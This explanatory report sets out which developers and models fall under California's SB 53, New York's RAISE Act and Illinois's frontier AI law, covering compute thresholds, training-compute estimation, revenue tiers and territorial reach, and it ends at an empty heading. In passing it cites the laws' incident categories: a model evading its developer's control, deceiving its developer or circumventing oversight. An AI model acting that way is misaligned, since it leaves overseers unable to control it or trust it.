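# Which developers and models fall within frontier AI transparency laws

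## What the laws require and how training compute is measured

A frontier AI transparency law requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose AI models to publish how they manage severe risks and to report serious incidents to the government. It does not require models to be licensed or to pass a safety test. California enacted the first such law in the United States, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (usually called SB 53), in September 2025, and it has been in force since January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (the RAISE Act) takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois enacted its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act in July 2026, using the same core template as the other two, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The European Union and South Korea have similar laws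 with different thresholds.

The three state laws apply to only a handful of companies, based on training compute and revenue. A company that trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations is a "frontier developer". If it and its affiliates also had combined revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, it is a "large frontier developer" and must meet many more requirements. The number of operations is a newer measure than revenue and harder to establish.

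### The duties and who owes them

The heaviest duty is to publish a frontier AI framework, in which a large frontier developer explains how it tests its models for catastrophic risk, what level of capability it treats as dangerous, what safeguards it applies at that level, and how it protects unreleased models from theft. The developer chooses its own methods but must follow them once they are published, and the state's Attorney General can sue if it does not.

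SB 53 defines "catastrophic risk" narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The incident must also involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or a model that evades the control of its developer or user.

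Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified model. The report must give the developer's website, a way to contact it, and the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and any restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their risk assessments and the part that outside evaluators played in them. Every frontier developer must also report critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control that injures someone, or a model that deceives its own developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. California and Illinois protect employees who work on these risks and report concerns about them. The RAISE Act, as set out in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), has no whistleblower section.

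The table lists the duties under the three statutes. The Illinois column comes from the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

| Duty | Who owes it | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic transparency report for each model | Every frontier developer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Report of critical safety incidents | Every frontier developer | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
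| No materially false statements about catastrophic risk | Every frontier developer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No retaliation against whistleblowers | Every frontier developer | Yes | No | Yes |
| Published frontier AI framework | Large only | Yes | Yes | From 2028 |
| Risk-assessment summaries in the transparency report | Large only | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Regular summaries to the state of risks from internal use | Large only | Yes | Yes | Yes |
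| Anonymous internal channel for employees | Large only | Yes | No | Yes |
| Disclosure statement and a share of the regulator's costs | Large only | No | Yes | Yes |
| Yearly independent audit | Large only | No | No | From 2028 |
| Maximum civil penalty for breaches | Large only | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

In all three states, the deadline shortens to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and the developer must tell the appropriate authority, such as the police.

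SB 53 requires every frontier developer to report incidents, but only large ones have to summarise their risk assessments. Some published accounts of the law get one of these duties wrong. *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) describes incident reporting as a duty of large developers, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists the risk-assessment summaries as something every developer must publish.

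A start-up with modest revenue and a very large training run has legal duties, but the main penalty clauses do not apply to it (see the last row of the table). In California, however, an employee who suffers retaliation can sue a frontier developer of any size. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for legislators, explains that the two tiers are meant to put stricter transparency duties on better-resourced companies while keeping a baseline for all frontier developers.

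### Models, training and weights

A foundation model is an AI model trained on a broad range of data, designed for general output and adaptable to many distinct tasks. The models behind ChatGPT and Claude are foundation models. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection gives the example of a system that recommends television programmes based on viewing habits as one that falls outside the definition.

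Most of the work of building a model happens in pretraining. The model processes an enormous quantity of text and other data, and the training algorithm repeatedly adjusts the model's parameters to improve its predictions. The data is split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words in the case of text. Parameters are the numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Most of them are called "weights", which is the word the laws use.

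Fine-tuning further adjusts the model's weights using a smaller, more carefully chosen dataset, for example to make the model follow instructions or handle legal documents. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and the algorithm strengthens behaviour that earns a reward. An open-weight model is one whose developer has published the weights, so that anyone with suitable hardware can run and alter it.

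### Counting the operations

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The usual unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is one addition or multiplication of numbers with a decimal point. People often confuse this total with a computer's speed, which is the number of operations it performs per second. For example, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection at one point describes 10^26 as a number of operations per second.

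*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) illustrates the difference between a chip's speed and the total operations it performs, using the Nvidia A100, a widely used AI chip. The A100 has a top speed of 312 trillion operations per second, so in a week at that speed it performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations. To reach 10^26 operations, a developer would need some 530,000 of these chips running at top speed for a week, or around 10,000 for a year.

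There are two ways to estimate the total for a particular model. One starts from the model itself:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The factor of six is roughly the number of operations that training performs on each active parameter for each token. The forward pass, which runs the token through the model, takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass, which calculates how to adjust each parameter, takes about four. The formula counts only active parameters because many recent models use only some of their parameters for any given token. A model with two trillion parameters that uses a quarter of them at a time counts as having 500 billion.

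Training that model, which has 5 × 10^11 active parameters, on 40 trillion tokens (4 × 10^13) would take an estimated 6 × 5 × 10^11 × 4 × 10^13, or 1.2 × 10^26, operations. This exceeds the threshold in all three states. Training it on 33 trillion tokens would keep the total just under the threshold.

The other method starts from the hardware:

training compute ≈ number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

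Utilisation is the share of a chip's top speed that the training run achieves. It is below 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for one another. If the same developer used 111,000 A100 chips for 100 days at 40% utilisation, the training compute would again be about 1.2 × 10^26 operations.

Counting training compute from the model is usually more accurate than counting it from the hardware, but the hardware method is often easier when the architecture is complicated or secret. It is also useful to regulators because, as Heim and Koessler point out, a cloud provider can check how much computing a customer used without seeing the model's design or data.

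### Sources of error

The main weakness of the hardware method is that outsiders have to guess utilisation. If the true figure in the example were 30%, the total would drop to 0.9 × 10^26, below the threshold. Peak speed can also mislead, because the same chip runs at different speeds depending on the number format.

Reported compute also depends on how operations are counted. Some software tools count a multiplication followed by an addition as one operation, because the chip executes the pair as a single instruction. *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, a guide from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, counts the pair as two operations, as chip makers usually do when they state peak performance. Someone who counted the pair as one would report half as much compute for the same training run.

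The state laws count a developer's later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward training compute, along with pretraining. Heim and Koessler recommended counting pretraining alone, partly to avoid recalculating the total after every round of fine-tuning. They found that fine-tuning usually took around 1% as much compute as pretraining, and up to about 14% in the largest case they knew of, except for one small robotics model at about 200%. The laws' broader count has proved sensible because developers have put far more compute into reinforcement learning since 2024.

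The usual counts of training compute leave out some computing entirely. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* discusses three cases: synthetic data, which one model generates for training another; reward models, which score a model's answers during reinforcement learning; and distillation, in which a small "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher". A student can gain much of the teacher's ability even though its own training run appears to use little compute. None of the three state definitions mentions any of these cases. The report on the subject by the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service, includes a separate case study on auxiliary models.

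No standard method settles such questions. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI companies, offers guidance in its *Issue Brief*, and Heim and Koessler suggest that regulators follow the Forum's approach. Papers and announcements also often leave out the figures that outsiders need. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, which documents how the group fills in its public database of models, says that estimating compute can be challenging.

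Heim and Koessler think these differences in measurement don't matter very much, because the compute in the largest training runs was growing about fourfold a year, so an error by a factor of two amounts to six months of growth. This seems right for the industry as a whole, and for any model at 10^27 operations, which is over the threshold on every method. But for a company whose best estimate is 1.2 × 10^26, the choice of method can decide whether the law applies.

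### Where 10^26 comes from

The threshold of 10^26 training operations entered American policy in October 2023 with President Biden's Executive Order 14110. The order required companies developing a model above that threshold to notify the federal government, report how they secured the model's weights, and share the results of red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a model do harm. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California's legislators had already borrowed the number.

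California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), or SB 1047, would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations if that compute cost more than $100 million at market prices, with a separate, lower threshold for fine-tuned versions. Its requirements went well beyond disclosure. Before training began, a developer would have needed a written safety protocol and the ability to shut the model down completely. The developer could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and from 2026 would have needed a yearly outside audit. Operators of large computing clusters would have had to check whether customers intended to train a covered model. Fines could have reached 10% of the cost of the training compute, or 30% for repeat offences.

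Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. In his veto message, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reprints, he objected that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security". He then commissioned an expert working group. In its June 2025 report, the group recommended transparency and incident reporting, and warned against relying on a single threshold for every purpose.

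SB 53 grew out of that report but still kept the 10^26 threshold. It replaced SB 1047's cost test for models with a revenue test for developers. Heim and Koessler estimate that the computing for a 10^26 run costs about $70 million, based on what they call an optimistic price for renting chips, and they cite evidence that the amount of computing a dollar buys doubles roughly every two years. SB 1047's cost test would therefore have excluded models above the compute threshold as chips got cheaper. SB 53 continues to cover these models and uses revenue only to determine how extensive their developers' obligations are.

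Before SB 53 passed, legislators raised its revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. New York's original RAISE bill based its financial threshold on compute spending ($100 million) rather than revenue, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. The state rewrote RAISE in March 2026, and the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the result as closer to California's law. Illinois then adopted the same two numbers.

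The threshold of 10^26 operations is not based on a measurement of danger. Heim and Koessler, who favour compute thresholds, acknowledge high uncertainty about how much risk models pose at different amounts of compute, so any threshold may cover too many models or too few.

### Why legislators chose compute

The laws use training compute as a trigger in large part because developers can estimate it before training starts. Chips are expensive, so developers plan big training runs in detail. Nobody can test a model's abilities until the model exists, and the number of users is known even later. A duty that applies during training or at release needs a trigger based on something the company knows by then.

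Training cost also rises with compute. Heim and Koessler estimate that a run of 10^25 operations costs about a tenth as much as one of 10^26, so a high threshold leaves out universities and most start-ups without a specific exemption. According to a California Legislature analysis, the sponsors of SB 53 made the same point to colleagues, arguing that companies at 10^26 operations were spending hundreds of millions of dollars to train their models.

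Training compute also roughly indicates what a model can do. Researchers have found regular relationships, known as scaling laws, between training compute and how well a model predicts its data, and better prediction tends to bring better performance on useful tasks. The link to risk is looser, and critics point out that capable models now need less compute than they used to. Heim and Koessler accept that compute is a crude proxy. They would use it only as a first filter to find models that deserve a closer look, and would base decisions about safeguards on tests of what each model can do. The Frontier Model Forum likewise treats compute as a stand-in until measures of capability mature.

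SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to advise the Legislature every year on whether to change the law's definitions. The department must consider how early a developer can tell that the law will apply, how simple that is to determine, and whether outsiders can check the result. A threshold based on test scores would have trouble meeting the first criterion.

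## California: the tests in SB 53

SB 53 applies to a company that has trained, or begun to train, a foundation model using more than 10^26 operations. A covered company has more duties if it and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) added these definitions to the state's Business and Professions Code as section 22757.11.

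### The foundation model test

SB 53 starts by defining an "artificial intelligence model" very broadly, as an engineered or machine-based system with some level of autonomy that can infer from its input how to generate outputs that influence physical or virtual environments. Spam filters and chatbots both meet this definition.

To be a foundation model, a system must also have broad training data, general output and adaptability. A large language model clearly qualifies, but a chess program that learned only from its own games does not, however much computing its training took.

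Some specialised models are harder to classify because SB 53 does not define how broad a model's training data or outputs must be. Training a model on every published protein sequence uses a great deal of data, but all of one kind. A video generator is trained on very varied footage but produces only video. The compute test may settle many of these cases first, because models for different types of data use vastly different amounts of training compute, as the governor's working group noted in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025).

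A product can also combine several models, such as a chatbot that uses one model to write answers and another, trained separately, to block harmful ones. The Frontier Model Forum recommends counting each model's compute separately, and adding the totals only if the developer has joined the models and trained them further as one. SB 53 has no explicit rule on this, but its threshold applies to "a foundation model" rather than a product, which fits the Forum's approach.

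### The compute test and the cumulative rule

A foundation model is a "frontier model" if its training used more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". Because the act counts both integer (whole-number) and floating-point operations, a developer cannot avoid the threshold by switching number formats. The act also does not distinguish between levels of precision, so an operation on 8-bit numbers counts as much as one on 16-bit numbers, even though the 16-bit operation takes more work. The Frontier Model Forum recommends the same treatment, on the grounds that a model's capabilities depend mainly on the total number of operations.

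The total also includes later stages of training, such as reinforcement learning, and any "other material modifications" that the developer applies to a preceding foundation model. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10^25 operations in pretraining and another 3 × 10^25 in reinforcement learning. Neither stage reaches the threshold alone, but together they exceed it:

8 × 10^25 + 3 × 10^25 = 1.1 × 10^26

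The model crosses the threshold two-thirds of the way through its reinforcement learning. The finished model is therefore a frontier model, and the developer must publish a transparency report when releasing it. The pretrained model would not have been a frontier model if the developer had released it by itself.

The cumulative rule would have mattered less when European legislators drafted the AI Act, because pretraining then made up 90–99% of total training compute, according to Epoch AI. At 90%, a model pretrained with 8 × 10^25 operations would have used about 8.9 × 10^25 in total and stayed below the threshold.

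The vetoed SB 1047 had a main test of 10^26 operations. It also covered a model made by fine-tuning with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, but only if the starting model was already covered, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill. The developer in the example could have argued that its model met neither test, because pretraining used fewer than 10^26 operations.

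SB 53 also counts small updates toward the threshold of 10^26 operations. If a developer starts with the same pretrained model, at 8 × 10^25 operations, and adds 5 × 10^24 every three months, the total reaches exactly 10^26 after four updates and exceeds the threshold with the fifth.

Suppose instead that the developer makes separate coding and medical models from the same pretrained model, using 1.5 × 10^25 operations on each. Including pretraining, it has used 1.1 × 10^26 operations in all, but each model's total is only 9.5 × 10^25. Since the threshold applies to each model, the natural reading is that neither is a frontier model. The rule is harder to apply when a company modifies a model that another company trained.

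### What counts as training

SB 53 does not explain how to count the operations. Epoch AI points out that the final training run comes at the end of a long process, in which companies run experiments at various scales, generate synthetic data and train models that they never release.

Computing used for experiments probably doesn't count toward the threshold. A frontier model is one "trained using" more than 10^26 operations, and the computing used for a small test model did not train the large one that followed.

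It is less clear whether operations from failed runs count. Suppose a training run fails after 4 × 10^25 operations, and the developer starts again from scratch and uses another 9 × 10^25 to finish the model. The total is 1.3 × 10^26 if the failed run counts and 9 × 10^25 if it doesn't. The Frontier Model Forum would leave out the failed run because the final model contains no information from it. If the developer had instead resumed from a saved copy of the weights, the operations up to that copy would count under any sensible reading, since the final model builds on them.

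Developers also repeat some calculations to save memory. A computer can discard the intermediate results of the forward pass and calculate them again when the backward pass needs them, instead of storing them. If it repeats the whole forward pass, training takes about eight operations per parameter per token instead of six, so a run of 8 × 10^25 operations by the usual formula takes about 1.07 × 10^26 operations on the chips. The Forum recommends leaving the repeated work out of the count because it does not make the model more capable. SB 53 refers only to a "quantity of computing power", which could mean either figure.

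SB 53 is similarly unclear about whether developers must count the computing used to generate synthetic data. The act lists what the total "shall include" without mentioning synthetic data, but it does not say that everything else is excluded. In reinforcement learning, the model being trained also generates large amounts of text, as attempts for the algorithm to score. The computing used to generate that text seems to count, because the act includes computing "for" reinforcement learning. So whether a developer must count the computing used to generate training material may depend on the stage at which it generated the material.

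In the related case of distillation, Curl (2025) suggests in *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them* that California may need to count the teacher model's compute too, though he acknowledges that this would be difficult. The compute used to run a finished model for customers, known as inference, does not count. *Beyond Training* (2026), a paper on regulating inference, finds that no existing compute threshold attaches any duty to inference.

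SB 53 has no margin for error either. The Frontier Model Forum would accept approximations that change the total by less than 5%, but an error that small could mean that a model with an estimated total of 0.97 × 10^26 is just over the threshold. A developer in that position would be wise to assume that the act applies. The act must be "liberally construed to effectuate its purposes", which favours coverage in a close case. Curl urged state officials to settle such questions in advance to avoid years of litigation. The Department of Technology's first yearly review of the definitions is due by 1 January 2027.

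### The developer test

A "frontier developer" is a person who has trained or begun training a frontier model and has used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations on it. The definition does not exempt universities or non-profit laboratories, and it does not depend on where the developer is based.

The act counts the compute a developer intends to use, so it can apply long before a model reaches the threshold. A developer that starts a run planned at 2 × 10^26 operations is covered from the first day. A September 2025 analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes the definition too broadly, including a person who only "plans to train" such a model and has enough compute available. The act requires the developer to have at least begun training, and its definition does not mention access to compute.

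SB 53 does not define when training begins or what shows intent. A company might form the intention when it approves the budget, reserves the chips or fixes the settings for the run. The exact timing hardly matters for a large pretraining run, because all of these normally happen before training starts, but it matters more for later stages. If a developer finishes pretraining at 8 × 10^25 operations and has not decided how much reinforcement learning to do, it is hard to say that it intends to exceed 10^26. It becomes a frontier developer once it decides to use enough additional compute to pass that threshold, and the main evidence of that decision would be in its own records.

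The definitions are also slightly circular. A frontier model is one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations, so a half-trained model does not literally qualify. Yet a developer can be covered once it has begun to train a frontier model. A court would probably have to treat the half-trained model as a frontier model, because otherwise the words about the developer's intention would have almost no effect.

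If a company abandons a planned 2 × 10^26-operation training run after 3 × 10^25 operations, it has not used the required compute and no longer intends to. Under the act's wording, it then stops being a frontier developer unless it has another qualifying model. A company that completes a frontier model keeps its status indefinitely, because the act applies to anyone who "has trained" one and makes no exception for models trained before 2026.

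### The revenue test

The $500 million threshold for a large frontier developer applies to gross revenue, which is income before costs, so a company making heavy losses can exceed it. Money from investors is not revenue, so a start-up that has raised $2 billion but sold very little stays below the threshold. The act doesn't limit the figure to revenue from AI or to sales in California. An affiliate is a company that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or shares an owner with it.

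A company's status can change each January. If a frontier developer had revenue of $400 million in 2025 and $600 million in 2026, it becomes a large frontier developer on 1 January 2027. It stays one throughout 2027, even if its revenue falls sharply that year. SB 53 gives it no grace period for publishing a frontier AI framework.

The table applies the four tests to some invented companies.

| Company | Training compute | Revenue last year, with affiliates | Status |
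|---|---|---|---|
| Retailer with its own language model | 9 × 10^25 | $40 billion | Not covered |
| Independent start-up with a language model | 1.1 × 10^26, including reinforcement learning | $30 million | Frontier developer |
| The same start-up, after the retailer has owned it for a full year | 1.1 × 10^26, including reinforcement learning | $40 billion | Large frontier developer |
| AI company one week into a run planned at 3 × 10^26 | 2 × 10^25 so far | $800 million | Large frontier developer |
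| AI company that has reserved chips for its first such run | None yet | $800 million | Not covered |
| Games company with a chess program | 2 × 10^26 | $800 million | Not covered |

### Released and unreleased models

A model can be a frontier model even if nobody outside the company ever uses it, but releasing it triggers the duty to publish a transparency report.

The act calls release "deploying", which means making a frontier model available to any third party to use, modify, copy or combine with other software. A developer deploys a model when it launches a public chatbot, publishes the weights or sells access to a single customer. Sharing a model mainly for development or evaluation, for example with outside safety testers, does not count. A trial with paying customers probably counts, even if the developer also learns from their feedback. The act does not define "third party", so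 it is unclear whether giving a model to another company in the same group counts.

Several duties apply even if a developer has not released the model. A large frontier developer's framework must cover the risks of using its models internally, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. It must also describe how the developer reviews its safeguards before it deploys a model or decides to "use it extensively internally". The developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. Frontier developers of any size must report critical safety incidents involving unreleased models, and the state's reporting system must record whether an incident was associated with internal use.

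If a large frontier developer trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations and uses it only to write the developer's own software, the developer doesn't have to publish a transparency report for it. The developer must still apply its framework to the model, send the state its summaries and report incidents. A smaller frontier developer in the same position would have to report incidents, avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk and respect the whistleblower protections.

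The committee explained in its September analysis that the bill covers internal use because the most serious risks may emerge well before a model is released, and transparency reports cover only released models. The July version of the bill would have required developers to publish their assessments of internal use. The final version requires only summaries and keeps them confidential. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet, still objected that a report every three months was unnecessary and that criminals or foreign adversaries might obtain the information from the state.

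### Exclusions from catastrophic risk

The definition of catastrophic risk has three exclusions. The first covers information that is already publicly accessible in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model. If a model repeats a published textbook's account of how a toxin works, the resulting risk does not count. Another company's chatbot would not qualify as a public source. The second exclusion covers risks from lawful activity of the federal government, and the third covers harm that a model causes in combination with other software if the model did not materially contribute to it. A fall in the value of shares is also not property damage, so a stock market crash could not by itself meet the $1 billion threshold.

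These exclusions reduce what a covered company has to do. Its framework can leave out the excluded risks, and fewer events qualify as critical safety incidents. But the exclusions don't affect who is covered, because risk is not part of the definition of a frontier model or a frontier developer. A company that is certain its frontier model is harmless must still publish a transparency report when it releases the model. If the company is large, it must also publish a framework that applies to the model.

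The July bill let developers leave some models out of their safety protocols (the forerunner of the framework) if they explained why those models posed no material catastrophic risk. The final act doesn't include this option.

### How the thresholds changed in 2025

In early July 2025, SB 53's only test for developers was whether they had trained, or begun to train, a foundation model using more than 10^26 operations. On 16 July, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed a second requirement, annual revenue above $100 million, and the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, agreed to it. According to its analysis, the committee proposed the change because the governor's working group had concluded that compute was an imperfect way to decide whom to regulate, and because legislators wanted to avoid burdening small start-ups. Anthropic, the company that makes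 Claude, had recently used the $100 million figure in a transparency proposal.

The amendments of 5 September raised the revenue threshold to $500 million, counted affiliates' revenue and created the two tiers of developer. The committee presents these and other changes as narrowing the bill to address opponents' concerns. The amendments did reduce the duties of a developer with revenue of $300 million, leaving it with only the basic ones. But they added the basic duties for a developer with revenue of $50 million and a model above the compute threshold, which would have had no duties under the July version.

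The September amendments also reduced the number of models covered. Under the July bill, the compute test determined only which companies were covered, and a covered company's duties extended to all its foundation models except any that its safety protocol excluded. A company with one very large model might therefore have had to publish a transparency report for a small one designed to run on phones. In the final act, these duties apply only to models that themselves exceed 10^26 operations. The act encourages, but does not require, developers to report incidents involving smaller models.

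The whistleblower protections are an exception because they are in California's Labor Code, where the definition of catastrophic risk still refers to foundation models in general. An employee who works on these risks at a frontier developer is therefore protected when reporting a catastrophic danger from one of the developer's smaller models.

### The argument over developer size

The California Chamber of Commerce and its two allies opposed the bill unless legislators changed it. Their main objection, reprinted by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, was that the law should focus on a model's risk rather than its developer's size. They cited DeepSeek, a Chinese company, as evidence that small companies can build models as capable as large companies' models. They also quoted the governor's working group, which had found developer-level thresholds "generally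 undesirable" and warned that they could miss small but important developers and bring in huge companies from other industries that were only exploring AI.

SB 53 partly avoids both problems. Revenue alone never brings a company under the act, so a large bank or retailer experimenting with AI is covered only if it trains a frontier model. A small company that trains one still has the basic duties. The trade associations overlooked this when they described the September bill in their letter as applying only to developers with at least $500 million in revenue. Their complaint still has some practical force, because the act's civil penalties apply only to large frontier developers.

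The associations did not want to rely on compute either. In July they had called it a flawed proxy that ignored a model's capabilities and might soon become obsolete, and suggested that the law could anticipate national or international capability benchmarks. The Chamber of Progress, another technology industry group, also wanted a test based on capabilities, along with how and where people use a model. But in its letter it criticized a "$100,000,000 compute cost threshold", which was in SB 1047, not SB 53.

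According to *Governing Frontier AI* (Tran, 2025), OpenAI, Meta and Google lobbied against the bill, and Anthropic was the only major developer to support it openly. Anthropic defended the focus on large companies, arguing that smaller ones were less likely to develop powerful models and should not bear unnecessary burdens. It also argued that without a law, competition could push developers to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes. In July, the Secure AI Project, one of the bill's sponsors, had described the new requirements as minimal compared with what large companies already did voluntarily.

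Some prominent critics of SB 1047 also praised the new bill as more balanced. Tran names Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, and Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, among them. The Legislature acknowledged the objection about small developers in one of the act's findings, which states that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time".

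## New York and Illinois: the same thresholds with different reach

New York and Illinois use California's thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue, so a developer that sells a frontier model across the United States will normally have the same status in all three states. The laws differ more in their other provisions. New York exempts some university research and limits its act to models with a connection to the state, and both New York and Illinois require large frontier developers to register. New York's legislature also started with a different test, based on how much a developer had spent on compute.

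### New York's first version

The legislature passed the original RAISE Act in June 2025. Under that text, the New York State Assembly's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), a model was a frontier model if it met either of two tests:

- its developer trained it with more than 10^26 operations, at a compute cost above $100 million; or
- its developer distilled it from such a model, at a compute cost above $5 million.

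"Compute cost" meant the cost of the final training run at average published US cloud prices when training began, as the developer reasonably assessed it. A company that owned its chips would still have used these rental prices. Heim and Koessler estimated that 10^26 operations cost about $70 million, so $100 million would have bought roughly 1.4 × 10^26. A model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 operations would have cost about $84 million and failed the first test, even though it exceeded the compute threshold.

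The first version of New York's law did not require a frontier model to be general-purpose. A chess program trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, at a cost of about $140 million, would have qualified as a frontier model, although it is not a foundation model under SB 53.

The duties applied only to a "large developer", which had trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on compute for frontier models. A company whose model met the first test also met the spending condition, because that model alone had cost more than $100 million. But a company that spent $6 million distilling another company's frontier model would have had a frontier model of its own without being a large developer. It would have needed 17 such models to pass $100 million. In practice, the distillation clause would mostly have reached the smaller models that the biggest developers made from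 their own large ones.

The original act also treated a developer's own use of a model as deployment, unless the purpose was training, evaluation or complying with the law. So a large developer would have had to publish a safety protocol before using an unreleased model to write its software. It could not have deployed a model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The act defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, through certain kinds of misuse or autonomous conduct. The maximum penalty was $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

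### The 2026 rewrite

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act on 19 December 2025, after agreeing with the legislature to change it. In her accompanying memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the bill would impose "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". She signed the replacement on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. The original act was due to take effect on 19 March, 90 days after it became law. On a literal reading, it was in force for eight days before the replacement moved the effective date to 1 January 2027.

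The new text, introduced in the New York State Senate (2026) as bill 8828, repealed the old article and replaced it with one based on California's definitions. It dropped the compute-cost test, the distillation clause and the spending test for developers. The change freed some companies from duties and brought in others. A start-up with $30 million in revenue that spends $120 million training one model with 1.7 × 10^26 operations would have been a large developer under the first version, with every duty in the act. Under the second, it is a frontier developer with only the basic duties. A company with $600 million in revenue and a model that cost $84 million has gone from no duties to all of them.

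The New York State Senate's *Definitions* (2026) gives the codified text of Section 1420, which uses the same tests as SB 53 to define a foundation model, a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. Morrison Foerster notes that the two states also share a definition of catastrophic risk. The definitions New York adds mostly identify the officials who will run the act, in an office within the Department of Financial Services (DFS).

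Section 1420 also defines a "person" as an individual, a company or any other nongovernmental organisation. A government agency that trained its own frontier model would therefore not be a frontier developer. A public university might make the same argument, though it may not need to in New York.

The rewrite dropped a useful provision from the 2025 text, under which a buyer of all the rights in a frontier model became the large developer and took over the duties. The current definition depends on who trained the model, so the seller remains a frontier developer because it "has trained" the model, and a buyer that does no further training does not become one by acquiring it. If the seller no longer controls the model or hears about problems with it, its reports to the state may be of little use.

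### Which universities are exempt

Under the first version, accredited colleges and universities in any location were not large developers to the extent that they engaged in academic research. Section 1426, as codified in the New York State Senate's *Exceptions* (2026), exempts only colleges and universities "in New York state", and only for academic research "regarding artificial intelligence models". Columbia University could use the exemption for an AI experiment, but Stanford could not.

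The narrower description of the research could also matter. A New York university that trained a frontier model to study how such models reason would be exempt. If it trained one to study the climate, the state could argue that the exemption didn't apply because the research was about the climate and the model was only a tool. A university that licensed its frontier model to a drug company would have to comply for that part of its activity. A company would not become exempt by training a model jointly with a university.

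Section 1426 also exempts Empire AI and a related institute, and their exemption is not limited to academic research. Empire AI is a consortium of New York research institutions that share a state-backed computing centre.

California has no equivalent exemption, so a university that trained a frontier model could even be a large frontier developer there. Many big universities take in more than $500 million a year from tuition and hospitals. This is mostly theoretical at present because training such a model costs so much.

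### When a model is in New York

Section 1425 limits the act to frontier models that are "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York state". The first version contained the same sentence. SB 53's definitions have no such territorial test.

Suppose a French company trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations on servers in France and posts the weights on a public website. It has no office, staff or paying customers in the United States. Publishing the weights counts as deploying the model, and anyone in New York can copy them, so the natural reading is that the company has deployed the model partly in New York, even though it did not develop it there.

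The act does not specify whether deployment happens where the developer acts or where the user is, so the company could argue that it made the model available in France, where it uploaded the weights. But if only the developer's location counted, a Californian company could sell a chatbot to millions of New Yorkers from servers in Oregon without deploying it in New York. A court is unlikely to accept that result in a law meant to protect New Yorkers.

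The word "operating" could extend the act further, because section 1425 does not require the developer to be the one operating the model. If the French company blocked downloads from New York, someone in New Jersey could still pass a copy to a New York bank. Once the bank ran the model on its own computers, the model would be operating in New York. Read literally, the act would then apply to the model, and the French company would have to report critical safety incidents to New York. The bank would have no duties as a frontier developer, since it did not train anything.

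The registration rule is narrower. It prohibits a large frontier developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York without a disclosure statement, so it applies only if the developer itself does one of those things there. Even if the French company had enough revenue to count as a large developer, it could argue that it need not register while it blocks New York downloads.

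Enforcing the law against a developer could be harder than establishing that the law covers it. A New York court would need jurisdiction over the developer, and one without offices or sales in the state could contest that. If the state won, it might still struggle to collect a penalty from a company with no assets in the United States.

Section 1425 excludes few released models, because a model offered to the public online is normally available in New York. It matters more for unreleased models. If a company trains and uses a model only in San Francisco, it has duties in California but none in New York for that model. If engineers in its New York office help train the model, the company has developed it partly in New York. If they only use the model, and it runs on servers elsewhere, it is less clear whether the model is "operating" in New York.

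### Registration in New York

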